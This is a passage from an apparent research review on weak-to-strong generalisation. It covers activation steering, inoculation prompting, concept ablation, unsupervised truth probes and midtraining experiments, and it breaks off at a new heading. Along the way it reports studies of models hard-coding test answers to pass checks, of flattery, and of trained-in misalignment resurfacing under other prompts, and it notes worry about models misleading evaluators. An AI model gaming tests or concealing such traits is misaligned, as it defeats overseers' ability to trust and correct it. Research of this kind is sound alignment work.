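Steering acts directly on the concept's direction in the student's activations, whereas midtraining changes the student's concepts indirectly, through thousands of documents. Steering doesn't change the student's weights, and the developer can turn it up, down or off.

### Finding a direction

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. For reply quality, a developer would:

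1. collect some good replies and some bad ones,
2. run the student on each reply and record its activations at one layer,
3. average the activations over the good replies, and separately over the bad ones,
4. subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a vector *v*. When the student processes new text, the developer adds *αv* to its activations at that layer, where the number *α* sets the strength. The weights of a linear probe also form a vector in activation space, so a developer can steer with those instead.

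This doesn't take much data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples per concept, half of which showed the concept. A language model can write the examples from a description of the concept, but somebody still has to know what the concept is.

Weak labels are a poor substitute for this knowledge. In the two-feature model, if the developer sorts pairs of replies by their weak labels and subtracts one average from the other, the resulting vector has a component proportional to *ap* along the concept and one proportional to *bq* along the error. If *a* = *b* and *p* = *q*, the vector points midway between quality and length, and steering along it pushes on both equally. The best method found by Wen and colleagues' AI agents doesn't use labels. It looks for a direction that reverses when the two replies swap places, but the difference in length also reverses.

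### What the strength does

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effect of *α* in a simplified language model. In their model, each concept is a set of words, and training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. Let *M*(*z*) be the average log-probability of the word *z* after texts that show the concept, minus its average after texts that don't. Steering makes the probability of *z* proportional to

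*p*(*z*) · exp(*αM*(*z*))

where *p*(*z*) is its probability without steering. If a word is typically four times as likely after texts that show the concept, steering multiplies its weight by 4 at *α* = 1 and by 16 at *α* = 2, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Most words related to the concept therefore become more likely and then less likely as *α* increases. Suppose three words have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, with *M* equal to 0, 1 and 2. The middle word rises to 32% at *α* = 2 but falls back to 14% at *α* = 4, when the third word reaches 84%. The concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, but it becomes concentrated on fewer and fewer words.

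Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small *α*, the loss increases by about

½ · *α*² · (average variance of *M*)

so doubling a small *α* roughly quadruples the damage. At the other extreme, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for real transformers that the output stops depending on the prompt as *α* grows. A student that compares replies would then give the same answer for every pair. In tests on eleven language models, they found the rise and fall of individual words, the mostly S-shaped curve for the concept and the quadratic loss near *α* = 0.

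Their results also show that a concept is hard to isolate. At very high strength, steering towards optimism made "religious" one of the ten most likely next words in some models, and steering towards lying did the same for "truth". Amplifying a direction for reply quality could similarly amplify length or politeness.

### Steering compared with prompting

Wu and colleagues compared ways of getting a model to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the researchers combined these with a harmonic mean. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

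| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This is further evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a direction just because a concept can be read from it. A developer who finds an accurate probe for reply quality may therefore be wrong to assume that amplifying its direction will make the student rely more on quality.

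Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without labels to break activations down into many separate features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that they work better for steering than the *AxBench* results suggested. When they chose features using labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, steering came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting.

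Other methods have caught up with prompting in this respect, at least in some conditions. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. On the larger Gemma model, this method scored 1.091 for concepts it had trained on, against 1.075 for prompting. For new concepts, it scored 0.934, against 1.091 for prompting.

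Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at why steering usually lags behind prompting. They ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering prompt and took the difference in activations. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt by varying its strength according to the activations at each word. This method compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*.

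But these scores leave out most side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Every activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more overall damage. For example, on the smaller Gemma model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It also lowered the score for answering the instruction by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

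Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gains, so they probably came from overlap between concepts. This doesn't contradict the theory, which measures loss on text the model has already learned to predict perfectly.

Prompting's advantage over steering may be smaller for a developer with weak labels. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train instruction-tuned models to follow prompts, which gives prompting an advantage. The students in weak-to-strong experiments are usually base models, and instructions did almost nothing for base GPT-3. *AxBench* also tests whether a model writes about a concept, and many of its concepts are close to particular words. Comparing the quality of two replies is a different task, and steering might do better or worse at it.

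### Shifting a concept and scaling it

Steering may also be the wrong operation for raising salience. In the two-feature model, the student receives the concept as *ac*, and greater salience means a larger *a*. Steering adds *αv* along the concept's direction, which turns *ac* into *ac* + *α*. This shifts every pair of replies by the same amount, so pairs with a large difference in quality become no easier to distinguish from pairs with a small one.

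To increase *a*, a developer would have to stretch the activations along the direction instead. If *v* has length 1, the operation is

*h* + (*k* − 1)(*h*·*v*)*v*

where *h*·*v* is how far the activations already lie along *v*. With *k* = 2, the concept's scale doubles. Heyman and Vandeputte's method is closer to this than ordinary steering is, because its strength also depends on the activations.

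A constant vector could still help in a real network if it represents the *task* rather than the concept. The direction for "this reply is good" is probably different from the direction for "judge these replies by their quality". Adding the second might activate the same processing as a prompt that asks the network to judge quality. To find this second direction, the developer would contrast prompts that ask the network to judge quality with prompts that ask for some other judgement, rather than contrast good replies with bad ones.

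### The linear readout experiment

The probe experiment by Burns and colleagues gives this view some indirect support. Fine-tuning on *weak* labels raised the accuracy of a probe fitted with correct labels from 72% to 78%, which closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers.

So the student's activations contained more information about the right answer than its output showed. Advocates of steering would hope for this result, since it means there is a direction worth amplifying. Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then using simpler probe-based methods to bring it out.

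The experiment doesn't show that the second stage would work, because the probe that reached 78% used correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels wouldn't have. That probe shows what the student represents, but one fitted to the weak labels could find the supervisor's way of judging again. Burns and colleagues also don't report whether weak fine-tuning made the supervisor's errors easier to read from the student's activations. If it did, the concept may not have become more salient relative to the supervisor's way of judging.

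Burns and colleagues compare their result with work by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) on misleading cues in training data. Networks trained on such data can give very biased answers even when they represent the intended concept well. Last-layer retraining addresses this by freezing the rest of the network and fitting a new final layer on data in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. For weak labels, this would require finding examples that the supervisor labels incorrectly and knowing their correct labels. Burns and colleagues briefly tried approaches similar to this one and to others from research on robust fine-tuning, without strong results.

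### Cues left on during training

Steering does not change the student's weights, so it cannot affect what the student learns if the developer switches it off before training. Leaving it on during training can have the opposite of the intended effect.

Suppose the training data shows some trait at a level of 1, and steering already produces a level of *α*. Training only has to supply the difference, so the weights learn

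1 − *α*

The weights learn nothing about the trait when *α* = 1, so the trait disappears when the steering stops, and they learn half of it when *α* = 0.5.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues used this to keep unwanted traits out of a model in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, and an automated procedure finds it from a description of the trait. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

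A prompt can have the same effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

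In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half came with the instruction about Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

These demonstrations contained two traits, both easy to name. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, came closer to the problem of a competing feature. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The labels were correct, but they had selected the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the rest always scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this relationship, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

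When the training prompts stated that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher sentiment, the model relied on ambiance much less at test time. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading cue. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

Wichers and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen2 7B, on programming solutions that all passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. These solutions were wrong, which makes them more like weak labels. Four of the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. With two of these prompts, the model later wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

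### Why a cue changes what the model learns

Tan and colleagues argue that the cue works by making the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the weights to change. Results from Wichers and colleagues support this explanation. They measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well the prompt kept the model from learning it. The correlations were 0.90 for ambiance, 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for flattering users and for cheating by Mixtral, an instruction-tuned model.

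Less surprise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the prompts worked even though none of them made the base Qwen2 model cheat before training. The model may instead have learned during training to cheat *when prompted to*. In that case, training would still build the behaviour into the weights, but make it depend on the prompt.

Later evidence fits this second account. Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues had found that a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil, used during training, almost entirely prevented this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained this way and found that they still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. The trait was still in the model, and weaker cues than the training prompt could bring it out.

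The method is also sensitive to wording. In Wichers and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". In preliminary experiments on two of their four tasks, the protection seemed to weaken with more training. This could matter for weak labels, where long training is already a problem.

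### Removing a direction during training

A developer can also take the unwanted direction away. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) do this in concept ablation fine-tuning. While the model trains, they remove the part of its activations that lies along an unwanted direction. With a *v* of length 1, the operation is

*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

This is the scaling formula with *k* = 0. It makes the feature unavailable, so training can't strengthen the model's use of it.

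Ablation and preventative steering both aim to stop the model from learning the unwanted feature. Steering supplies the feature, so the labels no longer push the model to learn it. Ablation stops the model from using the feature but leaves that push in place. If the supervisor's errors follow length and the developer removes only one direction for length, the student could still learn the errors from something closely related, such as the number of paragraphs. If *α* is too high in steering, the weights learn to counteract the steering, and the student may be biased *against* long replies once it stops.

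### Steering during training on weak labels

None of these experiments steered a student towards the intended concept before or during training on weak labels. The results so far suggest that such steering could backfire, but this is an inference.

Suppose a cue supplies an amount *g* of the concept while the student trains. The labels contain *p* of the concept, so with enough training the weights learn only the remaining *p* − *g*, but they still learn all of the error, *q*. Once the cue is removed, the student has less of the concept than its supervisor had. The table uses the two-feature model with *p* = *q* = 1 and unlimited training, and assumes that the developer removes the intervention before testing.

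| During training | Concept learned | Error learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Cue supplies 80% of the concept | 0.2 | 1 | 56% |
| Cue supplies 80% of the error | 1 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Ablation removes the error's direction | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that the student has no other way to learn the error. But the table shows why a cue for quality, the obvious choice, may be the wrong one. It makes the student worse than its supervisor, while a cue for length makes the student much better.

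Tan and colleagues' experiment with capitals is the nearest evidence for the harmful case. They wanted to suppress capitals, but a developer who wanted the model to learn capitals might have written the same instruction to draw attention to them, and the model would have ended up almost never using them. The nearest evidence for the helpful case is the experiment with restaurant reviews, where naming the competing feature during training reduced the model's reliance on it.

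There are two reasons to expect weaker effects with weak labels. The first is that a constant steering vector can't supply the concept in the way assumed in the table. Spanish is present in every training example, so a constant push can account for it, but the difference in quality between two replies changes from pair to pair. The model would need a cue that reflects the difference in each pair, which a prompt or a more adaptive form of steering might provide. An ordinary steering vector might therefore cause little of the harm expected from aiming it at quality, or of the benefit expected from aiming it at length.

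The other reason is that the developer could leave the cue on after training. In the two-feature model, with *a* = *b* = 1 and training stopped at *t* = 1, a student with the concept cue still on gets 81% right, compared with 75% for a student that never had the cue and 56% for one whose cue was removed after training. As with a more salient concept, the advantage shrinks as training continues. Leaving the cue on may be why Mallen and Belrose's prompt raised accuracy, since the prompt began every input and was presumably still present at test time.

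Midtraining and generative fine-tuning avoid this problem because they finish before training on the weak labels begins and leave their effects in the weights. Steering could do the same if the developer permanently amplified the model's activations along the concept's direction. In the two-feature model, this increases *a*. The idea would be fairly easy to test on an open model. Students could be trained on the same weak labels with quality amplified, with length amplified and with neither, and the comparison could then be repeated using ordinary steering, either left on or switched off at test time.

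## The view that the most salient feature wins, whatever was intended

A sceptic can agree that salience decides what a student learns and still expect attempts to raise the intended concept's salience to fail, because a developer without correct labels has no good way to check which concept is most salient.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the related setting of unsupervised methods. These methods use no task labels, so they depend heavily on what is already prominent in the model.

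### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe for truth without labels. One reason to want this is that a model might learn to mislead the people who evaluate it, and a method that ignores their judgements might still work. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimises the sum over all questions of

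[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 50% every time. Before training, the method also subtracts the average activation of each version, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can be this consistent, although the hope was that few features other than truth would be. For example, let *p*⁺ be 1 if the question begins with the letter A and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*⁻ be the opposite. The two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is at its minimum of zero, even though the probe only sorts questions by whether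 they begin with A. Using a slightly corrected version of the loss, they also proved that for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss as the first.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can sort questions by first letter only if the activations contain a direction for the *combination* of first letter and final word. Truth is also a combination of this kind, because the version ending in "Yes" is true only when the answer is yes. If the activations contain both directions, the loss does not favor truth.

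Farquhar and colleagues then looked at what training finds in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS normally separates positive film reviews from negative ones. When they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated the two words perfectly instead. Two simpler methods that ignore consistency also distinguished the two words: principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters.

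A more realistic competing feature is someone's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment.

In a third experiment, on classifying texts by topic, the worked examples in the prompt showed Alice giving the wrong answer whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion of the new text to be classified. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, while PCA and k-means usually still got the topic right.

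Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the film-review result may have nothing to do with opinions, because the probe could be checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end. The model was also right in one sense, because a base model predicts text, and after a prompt saying that everyone copies Alice, the most likely next word is Alice's answer. That doesn't do much to reassure a developer, though, since Burns and colleagues worried that students would predict their supervisors in the same way.

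They argue more broadly that language models have to predict text by people with many different beliefs, so the models probably represent what each person would say about a claim. Adding more consistency conditions would rule out "Banana", but it might not rule out Alice, because a person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that the unsupervised methods became more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths. They count this sensitivity to the prompt as a weakness, because nobody can say in advance which prompt is right. But it also suggests that wording can make truth more salient, at least in Chinchilla. The differences were less systematic in the other two models.

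### When truth competes with more natural features

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic rival features. They had the base model Llama 3.1 8B judge claims without reasoning first. Their methods included zero-shot prompts, prompts with randomly labelled examples, bootstrapping (the repeated self-labelling that Shrivastava and colleagues used), CCS and PCA. They also trained a probe on correct labels from a much easier task and applied it to the hard one.

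In the first experiment, the model compared a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and had to say which was more correct. The researchers added an extra feature to one of the two at random, so the feature carried no information about which solution was right.

| Added feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt reports that a professor gave the same answer | More than 10 points |
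| The solution has extra or altered punctuation | Less than 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor does the most damage because agreement with somebody is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the damage without measuring it separately. Unlike the other two features, the professor's answer is also reasonable evidence. Someone who couldn't solve the problem would be right to trust a professor, and nothing in a single prompt shows that this one is right only half the time. Some of the loss may therefore come from the model sensibly deferring to the professor.

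The other two experiments used features already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning, as it should. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

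Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The task in the prompt was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit. For every method except bootstrapping, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

These failures are harder to explain away than the one with the professor, because the prompt named the intended concept and a person's answer to the question would not depend on political leaning. Naming the concept can change which feature a model uses, as it did in the GPT-3 experiments with ambiguous examples, but here it usually wasn't enough. On LIAR, this may be partly because a statement's wording often reveals its political leaning, while judging its accuracy may require facts that a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't have.

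The exceptions don't give a developer much to rely on either. PCA ensembles avoided the rival on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and bootstrapping avoided it on Civil Comments but not on LIAR. Without correct labels, a developer wouldn't know which to trust on a new task.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that several label-free methods, including debate and bootstrapping, exactly or approximately maximise the joint likelihood of the model's answers. It proves that this succeeds when the model's prior already approximates the distribution that generated the data well. The sceptic doubts that this condition holds. In an extreme case, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy no better than chance on a preference that the model had no way to guess.

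### Ensembles and easy examples

If the most prominent direction is the wrong one, the right one may still be among the first few hundred. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined many probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA components, up to 256 at a time. They tried two ways to weight them:

- **By consensus.** Each probe labels the training data in turn. It joins the ensemble with a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and with a weight of −1 otherwise.
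- **By easy examples.** Each probe gets a weight according to how well it separates true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, a task with trusted labels. The weights favour good probes strongly. A probe that scores 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6.

They also trained single probes on a mixture of the two kinds of data, using the CCS loss on the hard task and ordinary supervised training on the easy one.

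Both ideas helped occasionally but not reliably, even though the easy examples should in principle help a great deal. Statements about numbers mention no professor and have no political leaning, so a probe that detects either should do no better than chance on them and get little weight. One likely reason for the unreliable results is that the direction for true statements about the size of numbers differs slightly from the direction for correct solutions or accurate political claims.

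Two other fixes also failed when the researchers tried them against the professor. Scaling the probes so that none dominated the ensemble made accuracy worse. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, to remove the features that divide the data most obviously. This method did not improve accuracy appreciably over the usual normalisation.

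Li and Cai describe a basic limitation of consensus among weak supervisors. Disagreements show how the supervisors' errors differ, but can't reveal an error they all share. If most probes in an ensemble partly track political leaning, their agreement is not evidence of truth. Correct labels can supply the missing information, and in Li and Cai's theory not many may be needed. To find the best way to combine *m* supervisors for a given student, a developer has to resolve at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student's representation is. This guarantee applies only to labels from the task itself, not to labels from an easier task.

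### What weak labels add

Canavan and colleagues note that they didn't test any methods that fine-tune the model or any weak-to-strong methods. This matters because even poor weak labels contain information that unsupervised methods don't have.

In the two-feature model, PCA picks the concept if *a* is larger than *b* and the competing feature if *b* is larger, even if the difference is only 1%. PCA doesn't use labels, so the amounts *p* and *q* in the labels don't affect which feature it picks.

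Suppose that the competing feature is a professor's opinion and that the weak supervisor ignores professors. Then *q* = 0, and a student trained on the supervisor's labels gains nothing by using the opinion, so its weight stays at zero however salient it is. With a limited number of labels, the opinion will correlate with them slightly by chance, but with 1,000 labels the correlation is typically only about 0.03. Weak labels therefore rule out most of the features that distract CCS, except those that the supervisor itself follows.

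For those, the sceptic still has a case. If the labels contain equal amounts of concept and error (*p* = *q* = 1) but the error is twice as prominent (*a* = 1, *b* = 2), the student's accuracy is 59% at *t* = 0.1 and 68% at *t* = 1, and it approaches the supervisor's 75% without exceeding it. PGR is therefore negative throughout, and stopping early lowers it further. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that PGR was nearly always positive, so the supervisor's errors on their tasks were probably less prominent to the student than the intended concept.

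Methods that reward a student for its own confidence are more likely to teach it the most salient feature instead of the intended one, because they give extra weight to whatever is already prominent in the student. Canavan and colleagues point out that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training resemble the unsupervised losses that failed in their tests.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, give some idea of how much labels help, although their labels were correct. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then used probes to try to read the correct answers from the activations on Bob's hardest questions. Each probe's score below is the share it closed of the performance gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one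 trained on correct answers.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, correct labels | 0.75 | – |
| PCA-based, no labels | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| CCS, no labels | 0.54 | 0.15 |

On the same questions, labels raised the score from 0.54 to 0.75. The choice of questions mattered at least as much for CCS, which lost more than two-thirds of its score when the training data included Bob's contexts. This may be because Bob's contexts add a competing feature that is absent from Alice's questions, namely what Bob would say.

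The labelled result is also mild evidence against the sceptic. Alice's labels fit the correct answer and the model's upcoming output equally well, but probes on the middle layers mostly generalised as if they had learned the correct answer.

### Weak labels with a misleading cue

The closest existing test with weak labels uses images. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data in which a cue usually goes with the right answer, such as water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. Let *ℓ* be the share of unusual pictures (a waterbird on land, for example) in the supervisor's training data, *u* the share in the pictures that it labels for the student, and *t* the share in the test. In their theory, the part of the supervisor's squared error that comes from the cue is proportional to

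(*t* − *ℓ*)²

and if the student represents the background in a completely different way from its supervisor, the student's part is proportional, by the same factor, to

(*u* − *ℓ*)²

When *ℓ* is 5% and *t* is 50%, the student inherits none of the supervisor's dependence on the background if *u* is 5%, but all of it if *u* is 50%. More balanced data therefore makes the student worse, presumably because the supervisor mislabels many of the unusual pictures and the student learns to repeat these mistakes.

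Experiments on four image datasets supported this. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, students beat it on average if their data was equally unbalanced, and the advantage shrank as their data became more balanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. This method can be used without knowing what the cue is.

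So a prominent cue that the supervisor follows doesn't always win. But Liu and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a final layer, and they didn't first try to make the birds more prominent than the background.

The unsupervised studies also didn't try to raise the salience of the intended concept before training, apart from what they put in their prompts. The closest evidence comes from another model that Farquhar and colleagues tested, T5 with 11 billion parameters, which they compared in two versions. In the original version, a single mention of Alice's opinion displaced sentiment. In a version trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat the opinion several times for a similarly clear result, and "Banana" and "Shed" were also less distracting. Prior training can evidently change which feature wins. However, instruction tuning uses correct answers to a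 wide range of tasks, which is much more than a developer with only weak labels could provide.

### A direct test

An experiment could settle much of this by combining the professor cue with weak labels whose errors the researchers control. The student would be Llama 3.1 8B, and the task would be to choose between a right and a wrong solution, with a professor who is right half the time. Two sets of labels would be equally accurate:

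| Weak labels | Agree with the correct solution | Agree with the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at random | 75% | 50% |
| Errors follow the professor | 75% | 75% |

To make the second set, the researchers would correctly label every pair the professor is right about and half of the pairs the professor is wrong about. Correctness and the professor's opinion would then fit the labels equally well, so the student's answers on new pairs where the two conflict would show which is more prominent to it.

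Before training on either set, one copy of the student would read documents about checking calculations, another would read documents about trusting experts, a third would read the same amount of unrelated text, and a fourth would read nothing. The researchers would then measure how often each copy sides with the professor before it sees any weak labels, which would give them the independent measure of salience that Canavan and colleagues lacked. They would also train copies from each condition on correct labels to find the ceiling for that condition.

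If the most salient feature wins regardless of the labels, students should follow the professor even when the errors are random. If weak labels rule out the features that the supervisor ignores, students should follow the professor only when trained on the second set. If a developer can raise the salience of the intended concept in advance, students trained on the second set should side with the professor less often after reading the documents about checking calculations than after reading unrelated text. They should side with the professor more often after reading the documents about trusting experts.

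A harder version would use a real small model as the supervisor. It would also vary how often the professor is right in the supervisor's training data and in the student's, as Liu and colleagues did with backgrounds. The document writers shouldn't know about the professor, because a developer with a real weak supervisor may not know which cue the supervisor follows.

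## Whether the raised concept survives labels that contradict it

Most of the evidence for midtraining comes from ambiguous demonstrations, where nothing in the later training contradicts the intended concept. Weak labels contradict it whenever the supervisor is wrong. Someone who favours explaining the concept in documents can hope the student will treat a wrong label as a mistake, while a sceptic would expect it to drop the concept once another one fits the labels better. In the two-feature model, a concept's head start fades with enough training on wrong labels, but we can't tell from the model how quickly this happens in practice.

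### The ship-dispatch experiment

Baines and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, though with demonstrations rather than weak labels. Their model acts as a dispatcher who must assign a trading run to one of several crews. It sees each crew's skills, recent workload and price, and can choose by either of two rules:

- **The charter.** A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules to break ties.
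- **Profit.** The run goes to the crew with the lowest total price.

The charter never mentions price, so the researchers could set prices that made the two rules agree or disagree. Training had three stages:

1. A base model trained on documents about AI dispatchers that follow one of the rules, mixed equally with ordinary text. A control model saw only ordinary text.
2. Every model trained on general instructions, so that it would behave like an assistant.
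3. Every model trained on 8,192 demonstrations of the task. In the ambiguous version, both rules always picked the same crew. In the conflicting version, the researchers replaced 164 demonstrations (2%) with ones where the rules disagreed and the assistant followed the rule that the documents had *not* described.

The test used new cases in which the rules led to different choices. GLM-4.5-Air, first trained on documents about the charter, followed the charter 90% of the time when the demonstrations were ambiguous, but only 13% of the time when 164 of them conflicted with it. A model first trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when the demonstrations were ambiguous, but 46% of the time when some conflicted with that choice.

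The control models help separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the demonstrations. The table shows how often each model followed the rule named in the second column.

| Model | Rule | Ambiguous, no documents | Ambiguous, documents | 2% conflicting, no documents | 2% conflicting, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 37% | 90% | 5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 43% | 75% | 10% | 5% |
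| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 22% | 65% | 8% | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Profit | 55% | 92% | 9% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Profit | 47% | 84% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Profit | 69% | 81% | 28% | 26% |

The 164 demonstrations changed every model's behaviour, including that of models not midtrained on the documents, so the effect of the documents is the gap between models with and without that midtraining. For GLM-4.5-Air and the charter, the demonstrations shrank this gap from 53 points to 8. In four of the other five rows, it shrank to 6 points or less. For GLM-4.5-Air and profit, it stayed at 37 points. Conflicting examples therefore did not always erase the effect of midtraining, though each figure comes from a single training run, so this exception may be due to chance.

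With about five times as many charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter only slightly more often after the conflicting demonstrations (17% of the time, up from 13%). When the 164 demonstrations favoured the charter, models that had read no documents followed it 65–85% of the time. A small number of examples that distinguish the rules can therefore have about as much effect as a very large number of documents.

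The 164 conflicting examples are enough to push the model towards profit because the ambiguous cases stop favouring either rule once the model has learned to pick the right crew in them. The only remaining errors are on the conflicting examples, and following profit removes them all, since profit fits all 8,192 demonstrations and the charter fits only 8,028.

The exceptions also don't look like random mistakes. If there were five crews in each case and the assistant sometimes picked a wrong one at random, the chance that all 164 exceptions would favor the cheapest crew would be about 1 in 10⁹⁹. A perfectly rational learner would also conclude that the assistant cared about profit, unless it was almost certain beforehand that the assistant followed the charter. The result is bad for a developer who wanted the model to learn the charter, but it doesn't show that the model learned badly from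 its data.

The model also retained its knowledge of the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed it on the charter's rules, asked how it would choose a crew, and asked whether it would put a fairness policy ahead of a cheaper supplier. It answered about as well as the model trained only on ambiguous demonstrations. A developer who measured salience by asking about the concept would therefore have missed the change.

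Naming the charter in the prompt did not significantly increase how often Gemma 3 27B followed it. Only writing out the full rules did.

### Opposing examples of harmful behaviour

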